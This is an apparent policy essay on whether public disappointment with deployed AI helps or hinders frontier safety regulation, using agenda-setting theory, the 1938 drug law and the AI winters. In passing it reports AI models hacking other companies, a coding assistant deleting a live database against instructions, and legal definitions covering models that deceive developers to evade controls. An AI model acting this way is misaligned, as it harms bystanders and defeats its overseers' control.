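# How public disappointment with deployed AI changes political appetite for safety regulation

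## What kinds of disappointment with AI are there, and which rules count as safety regulation?

Public disappointment with artificial intelligence (AI) is dissatisfaction with AI systems that companies and public agencies already use or offer, such as chatbots, phone assistants and software that screens job applicants. Governments may respond to a disappointing technology by regulating it, by blocking it, or they may stop paying for it or move on to other issues. Funding and interest in AI shrank after unmet promises during two "AI winters", one in the mid-1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. This time disappointment coincides with calls for safety regulation, meaning rules to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether disappointment helps or hinders such rules.

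Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. A customer whose phone assistant never gained its advertised features and a citizen who fears that machines will soon outthink everyone can both tell a pollster that they are unhappy with AI, but they probably want different laws.

### Four kinds of grievance

**Under-delivery** means that a technology does less, or arrives later, than its promoters said. Apple's Siri is a clear example. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver* that Apple showed off a more capable AI version of Siri in June 2024 and advertised it with the iPhone 16 that September. In March 2025 it delayed the features and pulled the ads. Buyers sued for false advertising, saying they had paid for something that did not come. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, or $25 to $95 a phone, without admitting wrongdoing.

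**Harm in use** means that a deployed product injures, cheats or misleads people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The paper collects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and argues that critics of AI too often assume the products work. The two grievances often have the same technical cause, but they differ in their effect on people, since a buyer loses money when Siri is late, while a false face match can put someone in jail.

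**Costs to bystanders** fall on people who did not choose the technology. The clearest example is electricity, because data centers (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) use so much of it. Gioino (2026), in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, describes Democrats looking for a way to lower bills without stalling the AI investment that helps drive the economy. Jobs are another example. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The study inferred each public firm's exposure to agents from how its share price moved with agent use across the economy, then compared exposure with hiring in 34.8 million job postings. A firm one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months, and the drop was concentrated in non-senior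 jobs. This is a correlation, and the measure of exposure is indirect, but it suggests an unusual grievance, in which people may lose out because the product works.

**Alarm at capability** is fear that a technology works too well or is becoming too powerful, the opposite of under-delivery. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

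ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has drawn several of these complaints at once. At least eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, which is harm in use. They also allege that OpenAI led the public to believe the chatbot gets adequate safety testing when it does not, which is under-delivery on a promise about safety. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, similarly said that some protections in the version for teenagers do not work as intended. The states further accuse OpenAI of creating rogue AI models that hacked into bystander companies. Idaho's complaint describes "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it has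 built protections for children, and that its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to an incident discovered in July, when one of its agents hacked another AI company.

A state can therefore accuse a company, in a single filing and without contradiction, of selling a defective product and of building something frighteningly capable.

### Why products disappoint while models improve

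An AI model is the trained system, and a product is what a company builds around it and promises to customers. A model can improve while the product still disappoints, partly because capability and reliability are different properties. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their measures of reliability included whether an agent behaves the same from one run to the next, whether it copes with reworded instructions, and whether its stated confidence matches its success.

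The consistency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues shows why an average score can mislead. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed at 80 percent of the same ten errands. The first always completes eight of them and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80 percent chance of completing any given errand, so its consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. The first agent's owner soon learns which two errands to do in person, while the second's has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues also cite failures outside the laboratory, such as a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They published in February 2026, so their results do not cover the models of late 2026.

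Business results lag too. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes an international survey in which 78 percent of firms reported using AI. By their executives' own estimates, AI added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years and would add 0.6 points a year over the next three. A worker whose employer bought AI tools on a promise of transformation could reasonably feel let down by a gain of 0.2 points.

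AI has continued to advance in mathematics despite these disappointments. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs, according to Williams. The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) also covers the verification. Weeks earlier, an AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had already worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*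 (2026). Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another problem from the Millennium list, a set of famous prize problems that includes Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year.

It is uncertain how far this ability extends beyond mathematics and programming. Williams allows that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, but failing at that task is a poor guide to what the same model can do elsewhere. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature, since a system has to work at all before it can work too well. That argument fit many products of the time, but given the results in mathematics and programming, it is no longer enough to dismiss the fear.

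### What "appetite" for regulation can mean

Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup poll reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). An opinion given to a pollster is the least demanding form of political support, because the respondent gives up nothing. Opposition also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone can strongly oppose a nearby data center and still choose a candidate based on rents or abortion.

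Data centers appear to have become a salient issue in some places before officials were ready to act. A New York Times analysis from August 2026, discussed in Alexander's *American opposition to AI grows* (2026), found that midterm candidates were increasingly targeting data centers and that politicians were behind voters on the subject. Alexander's own state representative had similarly told him that angry residents had brought the issue to her.

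Officials' willingness to act is another separate matter, and it doesn't always lead to new law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its contents as voluntary commitments on safety practices. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the message as "police yourselves". Trump clearly thought the subject important enough to summon the heads of the industry, but the companies took on no new legal duty.

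Political appetite is the willingness of voters and officials to spend effort on a rule. Polls tend to overstate it, while enacted laws can understate it because a popular bill may stall in committee or be vetoed.

### Frontier safety rules and other AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could plausibly have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. It stresses that the category changes over time, because a model can leave it as society's defenses improve, and better algorithms can let developers with less computing power build models with dangerous abilities.

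Legislators need a firmer criterion, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses computing power. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and models that evade their developer's control. A threshold based on computing power misses some dangerous models. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature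 acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

Frontier safety rules are rules that address severe risks from frontier AI. The main ones in law or under discussion are these:

- Developers must assess how likely their models are to cause severe harm, and test them for dangerous capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) puts both among the possible requirements, along with safety and security measures.
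- They must keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, safe from thieves.
- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each model's abilities and test results.
- They must tell the government about serious incidents, and may not punish employees who raise the alarm.
- They must let outside auditors check their work.
- They must stay within limits on development, the strictest being a moratorium, here a temporary halt on building more powerful models.

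SB 53 is one of the milder rules. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by Latham & Watkins, lists mainly disclosure duties: a published safety framework, transparency reports, and summaries of risk assessments for the state. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, also lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Most AI rules address something other than frontier safety. ZwillGen contrasts the frontier bills with state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Such rules can be very strict. A state could forbid companion chatbots for anyone under 18, or make it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake (a fabricated image or video of a real person), without requiring any developer to test whether its model can help build a weapon. Audits of hiring software usually check that each protected group's pass rate is at least 80 percent of the most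 successful group's. According to Raji and colleagues, those audits seldom test whether the software can pick good employees, let alone assess catastrophic risk. A moratorium on data center construction would cost AI companies a great deal and might slow frontier development by limiting computing power, but it would impose no safety requirements on models running in existing data centers.

Counting AI laws is therefore a bad way to measure frontier safety regulation, because a legislature can pass a dozen strict ones without reducing severe risks.

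### Does disappointment open a policy window or close one?

A policy window is a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. There are two rival hypotheses about how disappointment with AI affects this window.

The first hypothesis is that disappointment weakens AI companies' power to resist regulation. Rich, trusted and well-connected firms can usually fend it off, but when their products disappoint people, they lose trust and allies. Officials then become readier to listen to artists, unions, environmentalists and parents, who each had a complaint already. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, applies a version of this argument to a financial crash, which he sees as a significant opportunity to reform the technology sector (Hendrix, 2026, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*). Such reform need not include frontier safety rules.

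The last hypothesis concerns what officials believe about the technology. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, points out that experts on frontier AI earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, and that proposals against catastrophic risk depend on officials taking such predictions seriously. Officials who come to see AI as a bubble have an excuse to dismiss both the experts and the proposals. In his account, the proposals already had little support, because the American right dislikes the idea that government should regulate and the left doubts that AI is advancing so quickly. Leicht expects progress to continue through a crash, so in his view officials would lose interest while the danger was still growing. He reports that policymakers were already asking him whether GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025, had been a flop.

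The hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different rules. Leicht, too, expects a burst bubble to strengthen populist crackdowns on AI. A legislator can vote for product liability or cheaper electricity while thinking that chatbots are a fad, but it is hard to vote for mandatory tests of whether a model could help make a bioweapon without believing that some model might. The hypotheses also depend on the grievance. Harm in use and costs to bystanders turn allies against AI companies without implying that the models are weak. Under-delivery does imply weakness, at least to people who judge the models by the products, and the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about its effects. After a much-promoted product flops, the opening hypothesis predicts that bills on frontier testing and audits will advance along with other AI bills, while the closing hypothesis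 predicts that they will stall, even if bills on chatbots and power costs pass.

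## When does a bad experience with a technology lead to new law?

Most bad experiences with technology lead people to return the product, complain or sue, but don't change the law. Political scientists have asked since the 1970s why a few problems do lead to new laws, and four of their theories bear on disappointment with AI. John Kingdon described what has to coincide before a proposal can pass. Anthony Downs explained why public attention fades, Thomas Birkland studied the effect of disasters on policymaking, and Christopher Wlezien showed why demand for a policy can fall once government supplies more of it.

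### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed people who made health and transport policy in the United States. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarizes the result as three "streams" that run independently. In the problem stream, officials decide that government should fix some condition. In the proposal stream, analysts and experts work out solutions, whether or not anyone in power wants them yet. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what officials will support. A policy window opens when the three streams meet. Often a "policy entrepreneur", a person or group with a favorite proposal, brings them together by attaching that proposal to a current problem.

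An issue that reaches the agenda may still not become law. Later scholars whom Signé discusses distinguish an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a proposal, from a decision window, when supporters must win votes and survive vetoes. AI safety bills in Congress tend to stall between the two. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study presented at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, concludes that the United States has many such bills but very little action on them.

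For AI, the theory implies that a wave of anger will help whichever proposals seem to answer it. Frontier safety proposals are already available, and state bills on frontier AI share core elements that are now inspiring a possible federal bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS. But these proposals do little to address under-delivery, since testing models for help with bioweapons would not fix a late version of Siri. They are a much better response to alarm about what AI can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He said OpenAI now supported some bills it had not endorsed before because of a recent jump in capabilities.

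Lehane is not a neutral observer of the policy window. Signé describes research that calls large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote certain problems, offer themselves as the solution and lobby for the result. A company may announce that a policy window is open partly to influence which policies are adopted.

Signé also describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff of how public attention to AI on social media affects Congress. Members followed the public's lead on AI's economic effects but not on its ethics. If that still holds, costs to bystanders can get onto the agenda more easily than wrongful arrests can.

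### Downs's cycle of attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to a problem has surprisingly little to do with how bad the problem is. It usually goes through five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups worry about something the public ignores, although conditions are often at their worst.
2. A dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people feel confident that government can solve the problem soon.
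3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Downs's example is smog, which comes partly from cars that millions of people want to drive.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or avoid a subject that threatens them. By then a newer issue is usually taking over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs that government set up while people were paying attention almost always survive.

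Not every problem follows this path. Downs thought a problem was most likely to do so when it hurts a minority, when its cause benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting in itself. Harm from AI products in use fits the first two conditions well, because few people are wrongfully arrested and many like the products. Higher electricity bills reach almost everyone in an affected area, so that grievance may last longer. AI's failure to deliver what was promised seems especially easy to forget, because a missing phone feature is dull and gives people a reason to think about AI less.

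*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of the theory by counting 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Counting reorganizations is a crude way to measure policy, but the result supports Downs's claim that government doesn't go back to ignoring a problem.

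Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether people realize the costs before or after government has acted. If legislators pass frontier AI safety rules while people are alarmed, the rules will probably outlast the alarm, but if the argument over costs comes first, attention may fade before any rules pass.

### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term to events that happen at a definite time and place. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Apple's delay of its Siri features had a definite date but injured no one. Under Kingdon's looser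 definition, a well-known product failure could still matter as a symbol, but probably as a symbol that AI is overhyped, which is an argument against regulating it.

Even a disaster does not guarantee new law. *After Disaster*, Birkland's comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but only when accompanied by ideas already in circulation. The wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in 1989, with its pictures of oiled wildlife in Alaska, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which did no visible damage, had less concrete results.

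The law that follows a disaster may have little to do with its cause. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which included many provisions the political right had wanted for years. The official inquiry did not report until 2004. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which it had the power to legislate.

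The same could happen after an AI disaster. If a frontier model helped someone carry out a deadly cyberattack, Congress might increase the penalties for hacking and leave companies to test their own models.

### Wlezien's thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. Applied to regulation, the demand for more (R) is the level people prefer (P*) minus the level they think they have (P):

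R = P* − P

Suppose a typical voter rates how much AI regulation they want from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). The numbers below are invented to illustrate how that demand would change.

| Situation | Preferred level | Level people think they have | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| A law passes | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| No law passes, but companies make a well-publicized pledge | 7 | 4 | 3 |
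| No law passes, but people decide that AI is overhyped | 4 | 2 | 2 |

After the law passes, demand for more regulation falls from 5 to 2, although voters are as worried as before. It also falls to 2 if voters lose interest and no law passes. Pollsters who ask only whether there should be more regulation cannot distinguish these cases, so a drop in support after a disappointing year for AI might mean that people feel safer or that they no longer take the technology seriously. The pledge also lowers demand, even if it creates no legal duty. The White House accord of September 2026 may have had a similar effect.

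Wlezien studied US government spending between 1977 and 1991. He took the share of people who said the government spent too little in an area, subtracted the share who said it spent too much, and compared changes in this figure with changes in the budget. For every 1 percent that Congress added to defense appropriations, net support for more defense spending fell by about 2.7 percentage points, after allowing for how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. That is a strong response, but the estimate rests on only fifteen annual observations.

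People responded much less to spending on social programs. Of the five programs, they adjusted reliably only to the budget for welfare, and not to those for cities, education, the environment or health. They did respond to the five programs' total budget, by about 0.18 points for each 1 percent change. Wlezien's explanation is that the news carries less information about particular social programs.

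If voters also see AI rules only in general terms, a law on companion chatbots could reduce demand for frontier safety rules, because people would hear only that government had done something about AI. A bundle of AI laws might therefore satisfy the public without addressing severe risks. This inference is tentative because it extends a finding about budgets to a very different field.

Voters also need a way to find out what the policy is. On issues that divide the parties, they can guess from who is in power. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) points out that they can't do this when an issue splits people along other lines. Where AI is such an issue, people depend on news coverage and may hardly notice a technical statute with a computing threshold.

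### The drug law of 1938

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is an example of the streams meeting, and the proposal came first. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), it was common knowledge by the 1930s that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was obsolete, but people disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted food standards, a ban on false therapeutic claims, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, and a clear right to inspect factories, according to *Part II*, a chapter of its official history. Senate committees held hearings on successive bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935. By 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their disagreements, but the bill was still stalled.

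Franklin Roosevelt's election had given the FDA a receptive president, and journalists and consumer groups were on its side, but this support was not enough to secure a new law. Industries with a lot to lose opposed it, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a book-length history, describes a five-year battle between interest groups.

Congress still lacked a problem that it could not put off. Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections very effectively, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children that fall,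 according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work on recovering the elixir. With help from local officials, they retrieved more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The legal ground for seizing it was misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it.

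Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, was already pressing for a stronger law, and he used the case to argue for one. He complained publicly of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", listed other drugs that had blinded or killed people, and called on Congress to require that medicines be safe. A mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death and begged him to stop the sale of such drugs. Women's organizations backed the strongest possible bill, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

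Campbell was what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, and he seems to have been typical of FDA officials. *The conquering bureaucracy*, a Reason Foundation review of political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, credits Carpenter with documenting how its officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. Reason is a libertarian outlet with its own reasons to stress this, but Campbell's conduct in 1937 fits the description.

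The deaths affected what the bill contained as well as when it passed. Congress added a section requiring proof that new drugs were safe before they could be sold. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) describes how this changed the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones. Many advocates of frontier safety rules likewise want to require testing of AI models before release.

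Elixir Sulfanilamide's active ingredient worked, but the product harmed people who took it. The FDA had complained for years about drugs that did nothing, the medical version of under-delivery, but those complaints had not been enough to pass the bill. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects abroad, similarly led Congress to pass another pending drug bill in 1962. Although the disaster was about safety, that law required manufacturers to show that new drugs were effective.

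### Do crises cause regulation?

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) re-examined the 1938 act because it seems to fit the "tragedy narrative" that scholars of regulation often tell, in which a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with a law. They wrote that this idea is so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined" in empirical and historical work. They also pointed out that the fact that a law followed a crisis does not explain what produced the law. The drug bill was already about four years old when the elixir went on sale, and most of the disputes over it had been settled, so some version might have passed within a year or two anyway, though the section on new drugs seems less likely to have been included without the deaths.

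There are many exceptions to the tragedy narrative. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of their book *Policy Shock*, suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced little significant regulation. Congress created the Acid Rain Program, part of the Clean Air Act of 1990, without any preceding crisis. The book itself covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues wanted to study how crises change regulation, rather than whether they do, so they chose, as they acknowledge, cases in which regulatory change typically followed.

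Forecasts of AI policy can overestimate how often disasters lead to laws if they draw only on cases where a law passed. Suppose that major laws follow 10 out of 100 disasters. A researcher who studies only those ten laws will find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters reliably produce laws, even though the other 90 disasters were followed by none. Measuring how much a disaster raises the chance of a law also requires a comparison with similar periods without a disaster. If legislatures passed comparable laws in 8 out of 100 of those periods, a disaster raised the chance by only two percentage points.

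The same mistake can make a list of the conditions for new law misleading. All ten laws may have followed disasters with sympathetic victims, but most of the ninety disasters that produced no law may have had sympathetic victims too.

Birkland has a related difficulty. He can judge how "focal" an event was only by what happens afterwards, so he speaks of potential focusing events. People who announce a policy window while it is supposedly open lack that hindsight. *A superintelligence bill was just introduced*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, declared that all three of Kingdon's streams had met in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The post then conceded that the problem and proposal streams did not necessarily line up, and the bill has not become law.

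### What under-delivery usually lacks

Some conditions recur in this research. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that separate significant from cosmetic reform, including severe harm, identifiable villains and victims, and earlier reforms that opponents had blocked. He adds that the process often takes a decade or more, which makes the eight months of 1937 and 1938 look exceptional. In Signé's summary, Birkland stresses clear causes and organized groups ready to mobilize. Together with the drug case, these works suggest that new law is more likely when there is a visible victim, a clear cause, a ready bill and an agency able to act. Most of the evidence comes from crises that did lead to laws, so this list is a reasonable but untested guess.

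A technology that delivers less than promised rarely leaves a visible victim, and a missing phone feature does not move a president the way a child's death does. The cause is also often unclear. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison in the elixir within days, but a firm that gets little out of its AI tools may never learn whether to blame the model, its own staff or the salesman.

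Finding a ready bill is easier, but the bills already drafted address other problems, and under-delivery may not need a new law. The elixir exposed an obvious gap in the law, whereas Siri's buyers got their settlement under existing law, which showed that it more or less worked. Courts and consumer protection officials can already act against broken promises, but winning such cases gives them no reason to ask for the power to test frontier models.

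Harm from a product in use comes closer to meeting all four conditions, at least for rules about that product. Frontier AI is different because legislators want to act before anyone is harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that most policy-oriented definitions of an AI incident require harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopted that definition. An earlier version had tied incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Reports of such deception could give people alarmed by AI's capabilities a dated, documented event to cite before anyone dies, although there would be no victim to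 testify about it. The reports would not cover a product that is merely late.

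## What followed earlier disappointments with AI, from the AI winters to welfare algorithms and robotaxis?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers promised machines that could reason like people. When they failed to deliver, those let down were mostly funding agencies and corporate customers, and researchers lost money and prestige. In the 2010s, governments and companies began to use automated systems on the public, and some of those systems ruined people financially or injured them. These failures helped bring down a government, took a fleet of robotaxis off the road and led to some new rules, though none of these rules addressed severe risks from AI in general.

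### What AI researchers promised and what Lighthill found

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Haigh thinks AI depended on such promises because it had no products to sell and had to keep a few rich sponsors, mainly in the US military, believing that success was near. Sponsors could also lose confidence, as when American funding for machine translation dried up after a scientific panel's damning 1966 report.

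Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects in the early 1970s. Its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to survey the subject. Lighthill finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey and specialists' comments on it as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

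Lighthill divided AI into three parts. The first automated particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, and the second built computer models of the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable progress but had fallen well short of early hopes. The third part, building general-purpose robots, was supposed to unite the field, but he found the work discouraging throughout and saw little reason to continue it.

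He blamed much of the failure on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program planning a series of moves has 10 options at each step, ten steps give 10 billion possible plans and twelve give a trillion, so a computer a hundred times faster can look only two steps further ahead. Programs did well only when researchers had supplied a lot of human knowledge about the specific problem, which made a general thinking machine look remote.

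Lighthill compared AI research with an automatic landing system that a British company had built for large aircraft using conventional engineering. The Air Registration Board would not certify the system without convincing evidence that its failure rate was below one in ten million. AI laboratories did not have to meet such a standard because their robots were stacking colored blocks on tables.

### Did one report cause the British decline?

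Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, studied the papers of Lighthill and of Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. He found a more complicated history than the usual story, in which Lighthill exposed AI's failures and British funding collapsed. An overview in a later online edition of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics that lasted almost a decade.

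The Science Research Council had given Lighthill an early steer on the direction of his supposedly independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. According to Agar, Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and robots that played with blocks were bound to look bad by that standard.

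Edinburgh had local quarrels as well. A sociologist whom Agar cites found that AI's publicity and light teaching duties had annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. In 1982 Lighthill was still pleased with the outcome, and wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

Haigh goes further than Agar, saying that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify ending its support for Michie's laboratory. The evidence of steering doesn't quite prove that, but it does suggest that disappointment gave officials a respectable argument for a cut some of them already favored. This fits Kingdon's theory that people attach ready proposals to suitable problems, except that here the proposal was to spend less.

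AI research did not shrink everywhere, either. Haigh found that membership in the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, the years when the "first AI winter" was supposedly at its worst. Because the ACM is based in the United States, its membership figures are little guide to how British researchers fared, but they are evidence against the idea that Lighthill set off an international collapse.

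British funding for AI returned in the 1980s. In 1982, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and a colleague recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's AI staff and facilities. The government then included AI in Alvey, a national computing program, while Western politicians feared that Japan would overtake their countries in computers.

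### American cuts and the expert-systems bust

AI's main sponsor in the United States was the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a shift in the agency's priorities more than a general cut in funding. The Mansfield Amendment, which the council dates to 1969, restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. The amendment's supporters were worried about the military's hold over universities during the Vietnam War, not about whether AI worked. Lighthill's report then prompted the Defense Department to set up a review panel, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. Funding for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell, but researchers had to write more reports and show more tangible results.

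One funding cut did follow directly from a belief that AI had under-delivered. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. A system called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. Some DARPA managers concluded that the project had failed, and the agency dropped a planned five-year follow-up. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it agreed on evaluation methods with researchers beforehand, and it later held annual tests with the government's standards bureau.

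Those tests are probably the closest the AI winters came to producing a rule. They measured how well a system recognized speech, and were meant to protect the sponsor from paying for something that did not work.

AI's next boom came from expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion over ten years for projects that included a self-driving land vehicle. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

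According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, companies that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other firms could afford. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for computers designed to run AI programs. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research toward scientific computing. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had described much of this in 1984 as a worst case, including researchers hurriedly renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

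Neither Haigh nor the National Research Council mentions a safety rule that came out of either slump. Both wrote about money and institutions, so they might have left out a minor one. But such a rule would have had no obvious group to protect, because the buyers were companies and armed forces, which could stop buying.

### The computers that worked

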